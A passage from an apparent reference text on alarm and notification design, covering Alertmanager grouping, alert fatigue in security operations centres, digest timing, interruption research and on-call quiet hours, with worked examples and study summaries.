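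The guidance recommends *suppressing* an alarm, which removes it from the main screen but keeps it on detailed displays and in the log, rather than *filtering* it, which hides it everywhere. An operator who suspects that the pump isn't the only problem can then still check the flow and pressure alarms.

*Shelving* is a temporary silence set by hand, for example while a technician replaces a faulty sensor. It hides every signal from the shelved alarm, including real ones. The silence needs an expiry time because the operator who set it may go home without telling anyone. The Norwegian guidance describes shelving as a "last resort" and recommends that the system record who shelved the alarm, why, and for how long. These records also help identify alarms that probably need fixing, such as one that operators shelve every week.

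### One failed switch and 40 servers

Software teams combine several of these techniques in one program. Alertmanager, part of the monitoring system Prometheus, turns alerts from monitoring rules into notifications for people. The Prometheus documentation page *Alertmanager* explains how the program groups alerts with matching labels, such as alerts about the same type of fault in the same cluster of servers.

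Three timers control when a group produces a notification. Prometheus' *Configuration* gives their default values:

- The *group wait* (30 seconds) is the time between the start of a new group and its first notification.
- The *group interval* (5 minutes) is how often Alertmanager then checks whether any alerts have joined the group or cleared.
- The *repeat interval* (4 hours) is how long it waits before sending the notification again if nothing has changed.

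Suppose a network switch fails at night and 40 servers in one cluster become unreachable. Each server sets off the same type of alert, and Alertmanager groups alerts by cluster and type. The engineer on call reads the first notifications, means to get up, and falls asleep again. (The events are illustrative, and the timers are the defaults.)

| Time | What happens | What the engineer receives |
|---|---|---|
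| 02:00:00 | The first server's alert reaches Alertmanager | Nothing |
| 02:00:20 | Alerts for 37 servers have arrived | Nothing |
| 02:00:30 | The group wait ends | A notification listing 37 servers |
| 02:01:10 | The last three alerts arrive | Nothing |
| 02:05:30 | The first group interval ends | A notification listing 40 servers |
| 02:10:30, then every 5 minutes | Alertmanager finds no change | Nothing |
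| 06:05:30 | Four hours have passed since the last notification | The same notification again |
| 06:22:00 | The engineer has replaced the switch and all the alerts have cleared | Nothing |
| 06:25:30 | A group interval ends | A notification that the alerts have cleared |

She gets four notifications. Without grouping, she would have received 120, because each server would have triggered a first notification, a repeat and an all-clear.

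Grouping can also hide a new problem. If a 41st server in the cluster becomes unreachable at 02:07 because its power supply has burned out, its alert joins the existing group. The engineer sees it at 02:10:30, in a list of 41 servers that looks almost the same as the list of 40. She will probably assume the switch caused all 41 outages, and discover the dead server only after she has replaced the switch.

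The 30-second group wait is only part of the delay. Robust Perception's *What's the difference between group_interval, group_wait, and repeat_interval?* explains that Prometheus collects readings and evaluates its rules on separate schedules, and that a rule can be "pending" before it fires. If both schedules run once a minute and the rule requires the fault to last five minutes (illustrative settings), up to seven minutes can pass between the switch failing and the first line of the table. Each setting looks reasonable by itself, and the person who chose the group wait may not know about the others.

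A shorter group wait sends the first notification sooner, but that notification may be incomplete. Prometheus's sample configuration uses a group wait of ten seconds for database alerts. In the example, if only 15 servers had reported within ten seconds, the engineer would have spent five minutes thinking the problem was smaller than it was. An alert that clears before the group wait ends produces no notification, so the timer is also a kind of start delay.

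The switch doesn't appear in any of the four notifications. If Prometheus also monitors the switch, the team can write an *inhibition rule*, which mutes the server alerts while an alert for their switch is active. The engineer then gets a single page, for the switch outage. But the switch's alert has to arrive during the group wait, or the list of servers will still go out.

An inhibition rule can also mute too much. The team would normally configure Alertmanager to mute alerts only for servers whose rack label matches the switch's. But Prometheus treats two missing labels as equal. If someone forgets to label the switch, its failure will mute alerts for every unlabelled server that the rule covers, including servers in another building.

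### Security monitoring

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack, also combine signals. A central system usually gathers records from many detection tools and raises an alarm when several records fit a pattern. Many centres still receive far more alarms than they can investigate.

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21, from seven centres. Survey respondents who reported over 100,000 alerts a day worked in centres with fewer than 20 analysts. That is more than 5,000 alerts a day per analyst, or about one every six seconds of an eight-hour shift.

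The 99% in the title was one analyst's estimate. When the researchers asked what people meant by a false positive, most of these alarms turned out to be what one interviewee called *benign triggers*, in which the tool correctly detects its target but the activity is legitimate. In this reference's terms, they are true but nonactionable. For example, a tool may correctly report an outdated version of Java every day to a company that knows about it and can't upgrade. Counting these alarms as false makes the detector seem faulty when the problem is missing information about the customer's business.

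A fixed rule can't always distinguish harmless activity from an attack. One analyst's customer sold a product called a "drop table", apparently a piece of furniture. DROP TABLE is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an attack alarm. The analyst couldn't switch the alarm off, because a real attack would trigger it too.

Suppressing expected activity also depends on someone telling the analysts about it. In one centre, analysts investigated a surge of strange network traffic that came from a new security tool another team had installed without telling them. The networking team, who sat next to the analysts, hadn't heard about the tool either.

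Incentives also discourage filtering. Many centres are contractors that monitor other companies' networks, and an engineer at one of them said most analysts are afraid not to report something to a customer. Customers then have to do the sorting they hired the contractor to do.

Unlike a broken pump, an attacker can also exploit a filter. If a team mutes alerts about a certain backup program, attackers have a reason to make their activity look like a backup.

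### Triage by machine learning

In the centres that Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed, only two of 20 respondents used tools based on machine learning. Research has since grown quickly. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reviews 119 publications from 2015 to 2026 on systems that filter alerts, rank them, connect related ones or use generative AI to add context, and finds persistent gaps in the research. In *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2025) criticise the field's over-reliance on proprietary datasets. Outsiders can't check which attacks a filter missed without access to the alerts.

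The number of attacks a filter misses matters more than the share of alerts it removes, though the latter usually gets more attention. Suppose, for illustration, that a centre gets 10,000 alerts, of which 10 come from attacks. A filter that discards everything removes 100% of the alerts and is right 99.9% of the time, but misses every attack. A much better filter might pass 500 alerts to the analysts, including nine of the attacks. It removes 95% of the alerts and keeps 90% of the attacks, but the one it misses could be the one that empties the company's accounts. Even then, fewer than 2% of the alerts the analysts receive are real.

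Evaluators need to know which alerts pointed to real attacks to count the ones that were missed, and they often have to rely on analysts' judgements. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested such judgements in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*. They showed 12 employees of one security centre alarms from that centre and asked whether each pointed to a real security problem, and why. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could hardly ever justify the decision correctly.

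The 83% is a rough figure because it comes from 12 people at a single centre, but it is a warning for anyone who trains or tests a model on analysts' past decisions. A model that exactly reproduced these analysts' decisions would be wrong about one alarm in six. Those mistakes would be harder to find afterwards because the analysts' justifications don't reliably show which decisions were sound.

### Checking what the filter discards

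When a filter removes 9,500 alerts, the supervisor relies on it to separate real alerts from useless ones, which analysts used to do. Someone therefore has to check how well the filter does this. The same is true of a classifier that replaces approval prompts for an AI agent.

Reviewing a random sample of the discarded alerts is a poor way to find rare mistakes. In the example, one of the 9,500 discarded alerts is an attack, so a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including it. If an analyst finds no attacks in the sample, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the discarded alerts are attacks (a common shortcut is to divide three by the sample size). But 1% of 9,500 is 95, so dozens of attacks could still be among the discarded alerts.

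Checking a random sample of discarded alerts is better at catching common mistakes than rare ones. A common mistake might be a rule that has started muting a whole category of alerts because someone renamed a server. To find rare mistakes, the team can plant imitation attacks and count how many reach an analyst. If the filter discards five out of 50, it is probably missing about a tenth of similar attacks, though this only tests methods the team has thought of. After every real incident, the team can search the discarded alerts for earlier signs of it.

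All of these checks need the discarded alerts to be stored somewhere, which is the practical case for the Norwegian preference for suppression over filtering. Alertmanager has an optional limit on how many alerts of one type it will handle, which protects it and its users from floods. Beyond that limit, it drops new alerts and counts them, so an engineer can find out that 600 alerts are missing but can't find out from Alertmanager which servers they were about.

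Reviewing the 300 sampled alerts takes ten hours at two minutes each, while investigating all 9,500 would have taken more than 300 hours. The reviewer will usually find nothing, and Bainbridge expected people to do this kind of watching badly. Short sessions would help. Mixing some of the planted attacks into the sample would also help, because the team could then see whether the reviewer notices them.

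## Digests and the timing of interruptions

Alertmanager holds back a new group of alerts for 30 seconds so that an engineer gets one message instead of 37. A digest applies the same idea over hours, so the supervisor is interrupted less often but learns about alerts later.

News that a subtask finished at midnight can wait for an 8 a.m. digest without harm, but the same delay in reporting a failed pump might cause harm. For many notifications of intermediate urgency, whether to interrupt the supervisor or wait for the digest depends on what she is doing at the time and how soon she would have looked anyway.

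### The cost of interrupting and the cost of waiting

In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) turned this choice into a calculation. They had email in mind, but the method applies to any notification.

An alert costs more when a person is writing than when she is browsing, and the computer can't be sure which she is doing. It can estimate the probability of each state from her calendar, the time of day, the sounds in her office, and her typing and mouse movements. The *expected cost of alerting* is then:

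expected cost of alerting = sum over all states of (probability of the state × cost of an alert in that state)

Waiting has a cost too. The *expected cost of delayed action* is the value of the best thing she could do if she knew now, minus the value of the best thing she could do if she found out later. For example, a message about a meeting loses most of its value once the meeting is over. Horvitz and colleagues simplify this by assuming that each message belongs to a class that loses value at a constant rate:

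expected cost of delay = hours of delay × sum over all classes of (probability of the class × loss per hour)

People also check their email without prompting, so an alert only spares them the delay until they would have looked anyway. The system should send the alert if that delay would do more harm than the interruption is expected to do.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that a programmer is writing, when an alert would set her back six minutes, and a 30% chance that she is browsing, when it would set her back one. (All figures in this example are illustrative.) On average, an alert would set her back 4.5 minutes. An email arrives that has a 20% chance of being urgent. If it is urgent, each hour of delay loses the equivalent of 30 minutes of work. If it is routine, each hour loses half a minute. The expected loss from delay is therefore 6.4 minutes an hour.

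If she will check her inbox in half an hour anyway, the alert is worth 3.2 minutes and the system shouldn't send it. If she won't check for two hours, the alert is worth 12.8 minutes and the system should send it. Whether the same email should trigger an alert can therefore change from one afternoon to the next, which a fixed priority level doesn't allow for.

The calculation also shows why batching can work. Alerting her to four such emails half an hour before she would have looked is worth 12.8 minutes in total. If one alert covering all four takes six minutes of her time, because there is more to read, the system should send it even though none of the four justified an alert alone. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding up the values this way overstates the benefit when the messages concern the same matter, because the later ones add little to the first.

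They tested only part of this. They trained a classifier on about 1,500 emails, and one of them rated 200 messages for urgency on a scale from 1 to 100. His ratings correlated closely with the classifier's estimates (0.9), but he was only one person and had helped design the system. The result also doesn't show that anyone worked better.

The harm done by an interruption is harder to estimate than the urgency of an email. *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* (Achlioptas and Horvitz, 2005) describes one approach, asking people how many dollars they would pay to avoid an alert in a given situation. An office worker can probably give a sensible answer, but it's less clear that a refinery operator could put a price on an interruption during an emergency.

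### How often to send a digest

For routine notifications, a simpler version of the same trade-off gives an interval between digests. The derivation and its figures are illustrative.

Suppose each delivery costs *c*, however many notifications it contains. Notifications arrive at a rate of *r* an hour, and each hour of delay costs *d* per notification. If deliveries are *T* hours apart, each digest contains *rT* notifications. The oldest has waited almost *T* hours and the newest hardly at all, so the average wait is *T* ÷ 2. The total cost per hour is:

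cost per hour = *c* ÷ *T* + *r* × *d* × *T* ÷ 2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives:

*T* = √(2*c* ÷ (*r* × *d*))

Shops can use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock, with a delivery charge in place of the interruption and storage costs in place of the delay.

If *c* is 10 minutes, *r* is four notifications an hour and *d* is half a minute, the optimal interval is √(20 ÷ 2) = √10, or about 3.2 hours, and each digest contains about 13 notifications.

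| Delivery | Cost of interruptions, minutes per hour | Cost of delay, minutes per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each one at once | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Every hour | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Every 2 hours | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Every 3.2 hours | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Every 5 hours | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Every 8 hours | 1.3 | 8 | 9.3 |
| Every 24 hours | 0.4 | 24 | 24.4 |

Any digest interval between two and five hours is at most about 11% worse than the best one, so a designer can choose one that suits the supervisor's day. Most of the benefit comes from no longer sending each notification separately.

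The inputs matter more, and *c*, the time lost to each delivery, is especially uncertain. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) cites field studies in which people took 10 to 25 minutes to return to an interrupted activity. In laboratory experiments, people typically resume within a few seconds of closing a pop-up window. If *c* were only six seconds, the optimal interval would be 19 minutes instead of 3.2 hours.

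Lost time may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), people finished interrupted tasks faster, with no difference in quality, but they felt more stress, frustration and time pressure. A team that measured only lost time could wrongly conclude that interruptions did no harm.

The formula also assumes that notifications arrive steadily, that nobody looks at them between deliveries, and that any moment is equally good for delivering them. Reading time cancels out only if people read each item as carefully in a digest as they would if it arrived by itself. That may be true for a digest of 13 items but is unlikely for one of 130.

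The formula also assumes that every notification loses the same amount of value for each hour it waits. Of the formula's assumptions, this one causes the most harm when it is wrong.

### One urgent item in twenty

Suppose one notification in 20 is urgent and loses 60 minutes for each hour of delay, while the rest still lose half a minute. The average loss rises from 0.5 to about 3.5 minutes per hour of delay, and the formula gives an interval of 1.2 hours. At that interval, routine notifications interrupt the supervisor more than twice as often as they should, and urgent ones still wait 36 minutes on average.

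This schedule loses 16.7 minutes an hour. If the system sends urgent notifications at once and puts the others in a digest every 3.2 hours, the loss falls by about half, to 8.2 minutes, which is lower than any single interval for both kinds can achieve.

Some urgent notifications can't go into the formula because the harm from delaying them doesn't build up steadily. The operator of the steam generator described earlier lost nothing if the low-water alarm came within eight minutes, but could lose the equipment if it came later. An average loss per hour is meaningless for such an alarm. A designer should first remove any notification whose deadline falls before the next delivery, then calculate an interval for the rest.

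### Waiting for a free moment

A digest sent at a fixed time can still arrive at a bad moment. *Bounded deferral* is a way to avoid this for single notifications as well as digests. If a person is busy when a message is ready, the system holds it until she is free, but interrupts her if she is still busy after a set time.

This works only if busy people become free fairly soon. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005) checked this with 113 Microsoft colleagues, who had set rules for when they counted as busy, based on computer activity and nearby conversation. Over three working days, the researchers logged 4,803 busy spells, which lasted 43 seconds on average. The great majority ended within a minute or two.

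The researchers treat the length of a busy spell as an upper bound on how long a message would wait. This holds for any one message, but the average wait can be longer than the average spell, because long spells take up more of the day and so more messages arrive during them. The spells averaged 43 seconds with a standard deviation of 52, so a message that arrived at a random busy moment would wait on average (43² + 52²) ÷ (2 × 43), or about 53 seconds, which is still a trivial delay for most email.

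They also calculated how a four-minute limit would have affected a week of email for two of these colleagues. Alerts during busy spells would have fallen from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other. These are calculations from logs, so nobody experienced the delays or reported whether they helped.

Most people wouldn't call a 43-second busy spell concentration. Someone who switches from a report to a web page to check a figure could count as free under such rules while still in the middle of a thought. Supervisors also have much longer busy spells. During the five-hour barrage of alarms at Milford Haven, a ten-minute limit would have delayed every alarm by ten minutes.

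Achlioptas and Horvitz worked out how long the limit should be. Each extra minute of waiting adds to the cost of delay, but it also gives the person a chance to become free, which would save the cost of interrupting her. The system should generally keep waiting while:

cost of delay per minute < cost of interrupting × rate at which busy people become free

Suppose an interruption takes five minutes from a person's work, and a notification loses one minute of value for each minute it is delayed. If she will be free in a minute on average, the system should wait, because the delay would lose about one minute and an interruption would lose five. If she is in a meeting that will last another half hour on average, waiting would lose 30 minutes, so the system should interrupt her at once.

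Achlioptas and Horvitz show that if one side of the comparison is always greater than the other, the best policy is either to interrupt immediately or to wait as long as it takes, so neither case needs a time limit. A limit makes sense when the comparison changes over time. For example, a meeting reminder can be delayed for 20 minutes with little harm, but no longer. Someone who has already been busy for ten minutes may also be likely to stay busy for another hour. A limit also helps when a sensor is faulty, since it might report an empty office as busy all afternoon.

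### Natural breaks in a task

Psychologists have found that people who watch someone perform a task largely agree on where one step ends and the next begins. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, tested whether these boundaries are good moments to interrupt. They had 25 people mark the steps in recordings of computer tasks. They then had 16 students edit text, summarise short films and search for publications online, and interrupted them with a full-screen news story. The students had to choose a headline for the story before going on.

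Interruptions between steps, such as after an edit or just before saving, annoyed the students 56% less than interruptions in the middle of a step and 43% less than interruptions at random times. They also caused less frustration and time pressure. The students' ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly.

Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments for Interruption*, timed interruptions according to mental effort. In earlier work, they had measured people's pupils, which widen with mental effort, to find which points in a task demanded the most and least. They then interrupted twelve people who were planning routes, editing documents and sorting email. On average, people resumed their task in 2.06 seconds after an interruption at a point of low effort, compared with 6.69 seconds at a point of high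 effort and 5.66 seconds at a random time.

Part of this difference may come from the task rather than the timing. The best moment in the editing task was after the last correction, when the person only had to save the file, which is an easy place to resume. The saving over random timing is also only 3.6 seconds per interruption, or three minutes a day for someone interrupted 50 times. Iqbal and Bailey concede that a single well-timed interruption may make no practical difference, but hope that the benefits add up over months.

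In both experiments, a researcher watched the screen and triggered each interruption by hand, but software has to find the breaks itself. In a later pair of studies, reported in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007), statistical models detected breaks reasonably well but were worse than expected at telling small breaks from large ones. Notifications delivered at breaks still caused less frustration and got faster reactions than those delivered immediately.

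The *Oasis* system distinguishes three sizes of break. For a programmer, moving from editing code to testing it is a fine break, opening another file in the same project is a medium one, and leaving the project for a music player is a coarse one. Each application can specify which size of break its notifications wait for. Interruptions are less disruptive at coarser breaks, but those breaks come less often, so notifications wait longer. A good time for a digest is often a coarse break that already exists, such as the start of a shift or the end of lunch.

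### Three deliveries a day

The best direct evidence on batching comes from phones. For *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues recruited phone owners in India through an online labour market. After a week of normal use, an app controlled each person's notifications for two weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to get notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day (9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.), or not at all. Everyone could still open their other apps to check for messages.

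The analysis covers the 237 people who completed at least three-quarters of the daily surveys and excludes the 108 who did not. People whose notifications were changed were about as likely to reach that threshold as those with normal notifications. The table gives average answers to the daily questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Daily rating | As usual | Hourly | Three a day | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
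| Interrupted by notifications | 2.86 | 2.39 | 2.32 | 2.07 |
| Easy to concentrate | 4.55 | 4.86 | 5.18 | 4.83 |
| Productive | 4.37 | 4.71 | 4.94 | 4.50 |
| Stressed | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42 | 2.94 |
| Anxious | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.89 | 3.17 |
| Missing important notifications | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62 | 3.47 |

Three deliveries a day helped on most of these measures. Compared with people whose notifications came as usual, this group found it easier to concentrate, felt more productive and less stressed, and unlocked their phones less often, 37 times against 57. The differences were mostly around half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium effect. (The paper's abstract lists "lower productivity" among the effects of batching, but its data show the opposite.)

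Delivering notifications hourly made people feel less interrupted but changed little else. People who got no notifications also felt less interrupted, but they did not concentrate significantly better and were more anxious.

Batching also had a drawback, because people who got three deliveries a day felt more strongly that they were missing important notifications than people with normal delivery did. On average, they felt this slightly more strongly than even the people who got no notifications.

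Fitz and colleagues compared the groups on 28 measures and did not adjust for the number of tests. One or two apparent effects would be expected by chance alone. They found considerably more, but several, including those for daily stress and productivity, only just reached statistical significance. The evidence for better attention is stronger. All the measures except phone unlocks were self-reported. When asked some weeks later, participants did not report having noticed the benefits. The researchers take this as a sign that expectations did not create the effects, but it also suggests that the effects were not dramatic.

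### Turning notifications off

The group with no notifications did not do best, which suggests that having fewer interruptions is not all that matters. The available trials have conflicting results, and more evidence would help explain why this group did not do best.

In *Silence Your Phones*, Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn (2016) had 221 Canadian students spend one week with alerts on and the phone within reach, and another with alerts off and the phone out of sight. Half did the weeks in the opposite order. The students reported more inattention and restlessness in the week with alerts on.

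*Beyond the Buzz* (Dekker and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered trial of 205 people. The researchers published their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Turning notifications off for a week did not change how often participants checked their phones, how long they used them, their productivity or their distraction. Participants felt that checking had become less of a habit, but their fear of missing out rose.

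The designs explain some of the disagreement. The Canadian experiment compared a silent phone in a bag with a phone that students had been told to keep close with the sound on, a much larger contrast than the one between normal settings and silence. Hiding the phone may also have helped by itself. Fitz and colleagues suggest that the results also differed because the students could switch their alerts back on when they needed to, while an app controlled the phones of the people in India.

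When Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) had office workers turn off email notifications for a week, some checked their email more often and others less. Only about a quarter of the notifications had made people switch to their email immediately. People had mostly used them to keep track of what had arrived, and without them, some had to check their email to find out.

Silence can therefore use up the attention it was supposed to save, because people worry and check for news. Digests may not prevent this, even though people know the news will come. In the results from India, people who received three deliveries a day felt they were missing things, although everything arrived within about 12 hours.

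### From phones to control rooms

These trials measured stress, mood, attention and phone use among people receiving ordinary messages from friends, shops and colleagues. They did not measure whether anyone noticed a fault. If batching made someone in India read an important message six hours late, the delay would have appeared in the surveys, if at all, only as a slightly worse rating of that day.

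For a supervisor, the delay could be the most important outcome. The fear of missing something is also fairly reasonable for an operator whose batched messages might include an early sign of a leak, while for a person waiting for gossip it is a nuisance. McFarlane's stretcher game, where scheduling made people late with the puzzles, may be a better guide to the risk of delay than the phone trials.

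Interruptions may also differ in how much they disrupt people. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey by Mehrotra and Musolesi, reports that people find an interruption less disruptive when it is highly relevant to what they are doing. A shopping offer may therefore disturb a programmer more than a message about a pump disturbs an operator who is watching that part of the plant. The operator's *c* would then be smaller and the best interval shorter.

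The evidence does apply to the part of supervisors' work spent writing reports, editing documents and planning their day. A routine message in the middle of a sentence probably annoys them as much as it did the students in Illinois. If a message really is routine, delaying it a minute or two until a break does almost no harm, and delivering such messages a few times a day is a sensible starting point. The phone trials don't support batching anything that might need a prompt response.

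### What a digest needs if people are to read it

A supervisor is more likely to stop opening a digest if it is a long list in order of arrival. Horvitz and colleagues' email program sorted messages by urgency instead. For a supervisor, it is better to sort items first by whether they need a decision from her.

Suppose the programmer from the earlier example, whose AI agent works overnight, comes to her desk at 8 a.m. Her digest might look like this (the details are illustrative):

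| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Heading | Tuesday, 8 a.m. Covers 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. |
| Decide | Allow a change to the production database? Three subtasks have been waiting since 3 a.m. |
| Decide | Raise the $100 spending limit? The agent has spent $92 and will reach the limit at noon. |
| Know | 14 subtasks finished. One test failed 40 times and passed each time on a retry. |
| Left out | 212 routine entries, with a link to the full list |

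The decisions come first, with the one that is holding up work at the top. If a phone call takes her away after two lines, she has still seen everything that needs an answer. Each of those lines includes the information she needs to decide, such as when the money will run out. If a line said only "budget warning", she would have to look for the rest, like the nurses whose phones displayed a room number and the word "monitor".

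The count of omitted items shows the supervisor how much the digest leaves out. She will rarely open the full list, but she can notice when the count changes. If it is usually about 200 and one morning it is 9,000, something has gone wrong, even if no single entry deserved a line in the digest. A count of zero is just as suspicious, because the program collecting the entries may have stopped.

Sending the digest at a fixed time lets her plan for it and notice when it doesn't come. It should also arrive early enough for her to act on it. If she has to decide about the spending limit by noon, a digest at 8 a.m. gives her four hours, while one at 11:45 gives her 15 minutes. For a team, the half hour before a morning meeting is often better than the end of the day, when everyone is about to go home.

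These rules follow from the purpose of a digest and have much less experimental support than the advice on timing interruptions. They also may not stop people from checking between deliveries. A supervisor can wait for an 8 a.m. digest only if she trusts that anything urgent will reach her sooner.

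## Quiet hours and the rules for breaking them

That trust matters most at night, when the next digest may be eight hours away and an alert would wake her. *Quiet hours* are a period when the system holds back notifications, and a *bypass rule* is a condition under which it delivers one anyway.

### A schedule, a queue, a test and a release

PagerDuty, which sells software for on-call teams, lets a team schedule quiet hours by setting "support hours" for each service it monitors (*Configurable Service Settings*). Outside those hours the software still records every incident, but it can mark new ones low-urgency. Each engineer's own settings determine whether and how her phone alerts her to low-urgency incidents. An engineer who has set her phone to ring for everything will still wake up. Services are high-urgency by default, so a team has no quiet hours until it changes the settings.

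The problem behind a held notification can get worse while the notification waits in the queue. A disk that was 85% full at midnight might be 99% full by three. The system should apply the bypass test again whenever a held item changes. PagerDuty's *Dynamic Notifications* describes a setting that does this, raising an incident from low to high urgency if its alert changes from "warning" to "critical". The urgency doesn't fall again if the alert goes back to "warning". That makes some sense at night, since lowering the urgency wouldn't undo the interruption, but one brief spike is enough to ring the engineer's phone. PagerDuty also offers a start delay, a pause of 2 to 15 minutes for alerts that tend to clear by themselves.

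In the morning the system has to deliver the notifications it held overnight. PagerDuty has an option that raises every unacknowledged incident to high urgency when support hours start, and PagerDuty then keeps notifying people until someone responds. If, for example, 25 incidents have built up overnight and each one triggers a push message, a text and a phone call, the engineer starts her day with 75 interruptions. It would be better to merge duplicates, show only a count of the faults that have already cleared, and put most of the rest in a digest. Interrupting her is much less disruptive at 9 a.m. than at 3 a.m., so some held items will now deserve an alert, but probably not all 25.

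A held notification can also be lost if its incident closes before the hold ends. PagerDuty can close incidents automatically after a set time, and then sends nothing more about them. If a team sets that time to four hours, an incident that opens at 2 a.m. and is held until 9 a.m. closes at 6 a.m., and nobody is notified. The feature is off by default, except on services with more than 100,000 open incidents, where PagerDuty closes new ones after 24 hours. On those services, an incident held from Friday night until Monday closes on Saturday night.

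### When to wake someone

The bypass test compares the harm from waiting with the harm from waking someone. The system should wake her when:

probability that the problem is real × extra loss from waiting until morning > cost of waking her

Suppose, for illustration, that waiting could add 5,000 to the loss and that waking her counts as a loss of 300, in whatever unit the team prefers. If the probability of the added loss is 20%, the expected loss from waiting is 1,000, so the system should call her. At 2% it is 100, so the system should let her sleep. The break-even probability is 300 ÷ 5,000, or 6%.

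The extra loss includes only what she could prevent by acting now, so it is zero for an outage that she can't fix.

The expected benefit of waking the supervisor also shrinks as the night goes on. If quiet hours run from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. and the 5,000 loss builds up evenly, each hour of waiting adds 625. At 5 a.m. only 1,250 can still be saved, and a 20% chance of saving it is worth 250, which is too little to justify a call. An event that should have woken her at midnight can wait from about 4:36 a.m. onwards. This doesn't hold for losses that come all at once, such as when a tank overflows at 6 a.m.

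Ewaschuk asks engineers a yes-or-no version of the same question, whether the action could wait until they wake up. His other rule, that an alert is broken if it is right less than half the time, seems to conflict with waking someone for an alert that has a 20% chance of being real. With a loss of 5,000, a 50% cut-off makes sense only if waking her costs 2,500. The real cost may be closer to that than it seems, because an alert that is real 20% of the time wakes her for nothing four times out of five, and each false alarm makes her slower to believe the next call. A team that counts only the lost sleep will set the cost too low.

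### Sleeping on call

Being on call can affect sleep even when the phone never rings, and Australian researchers ran a series of laboratory studies to find out why. Jay, Aisbett and Ferguson (2016), in *Expectation of a loud alarm is not associated with changes*, told 16 healthy young men to expect a loud alarm during the night, followed by two hours of tests. The men's measured sleep didn't differ significantly from a night when they expected no alarm.

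*Are Individuals with Low Trait Anxiety Better Suited to On-Call Work?* (Sprajcer, Jay and colleagues, 2020) combines three experiments with 70 men aged 20 to 35. Each man spent four nights in a laboratory without clocks: one to get used to the laboratory, one off call and two on call. The researchers woke the men only at the end of eight hours in bed, so any lost sleep came from expecting a call. Whether a man was anxious by temperament made little difference.

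In one of these experiments, 24 men expected a siren on one night and a quiet burst of white noise on another. The researchers told them that nobody had ever slept through the siren but that some people had missed the quiet alarm. Sprajcer, Jay and colleagues (2018), in *How the likelihood of missing the alarm during an on-call shift*, report these averages:

| | Off call | Loud alarm | Quiet alarm |
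|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before bed (20–80) | 29.4 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
| Minutes asleep | 447.8 | 441.9 | 439.9 |
| Minutes to fall asleep | 11.2 | 10.9 | 15.9 |
| Minutes awake later in the night | 21.0 | 27.2 | 24.2 |
| Sleepiness next day (1–9) | 3.49 | 3.77 | 4.10 |

Both alarms made the men more anxious, but only the quiet one shortened their sleep significantly, by 7.9 minutes. On the quiet-alarm night, four men pressed the button to answer an alarm that had never sounded. The men reacted fastest on the day after the loud-alarm night. The off-call night always came first, so they could have been slower after it because they had had less practice. Practice can't explain the difference between the two alarms, because their order varied.

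In another of the experiments, Sprajcer, Jay and colleagues (2018) told men either that they would definitely get a call or that they might. *Uncertain call likelihood negatively affects sleep and next day cognitive performance* reports that the men were more anxious when a call was definite, but got less non-dreaming sleep and did worse on the next day's tests when it was only possible. People on call normally know only that a call is possible, so quiet hours with a bypass rule don't give a supervisor the same night as being off duty.

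These effects are small, and other studies have found conflicting results. *The Intention to React to Sounds Induces Sleep Disturbances*, a pilot study, found that people who had been told to react to sounds slept less efficiently even when no sound came. Ziebertz, Beckers and colleagues (2017), in *The effect on sleep of being on-call*, had 96 students sleep at home with their phones on. The students reported about three awakenings on the on-call night and 1.6 on the off-call night, and rated their sleep as worse when on call. Their wrist monitors recorded almost the same amount of sleep on both nights, 7 hours 27 minutes on call and 7 hours 23 minutes off call. These monitors infer sleep from movement, so they can record someone who lies still and worries as asleep.

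Being on call shortens sleep by eight minutes even on a night with no calls. Real duty can shorten it far more. The 32 doctors in *The measurement of mental fatigue following an overnight on-call duty among doctors* slept 2.2 hours on call, compared with their usual 6.7. A call may also wake other people. In *Impacts of Australian Firefighters' On-Call Work Arrangements on the Sleep of Partners*, more than three-quarters of partners said the callout alarm disturbed their sleep.

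The eight minutes matter when a designer is deciding whether to keep someone on call at all, because that person loses them whether or not the system calls. Any further loss comes with each page. Sprajcer and colleagues suggest giving on-call workers two separate ways to receive a call, so they worry less about missing one. Adding a second way is cheap and would probably be worth doing even if it saved no sleep, because some calls do get missed.

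### Who may declare something urgent

The inequality assumes that whoever applies it cares about both sides, but the person or program that declares an emergency often isn't the one who wakes up.

In PagerDuty, the team usually chooses in advance which alerts can break quiet hours, either through its settings or based on the severity that the monitoring tool assigns. A person who reports an incident by hand can choose its urgency, which overrides the support hours. This is useful when a customer notices a fault that the monitoring missed, but it also lets a colleague in another time zone wake an engineer with a question that could have waited.

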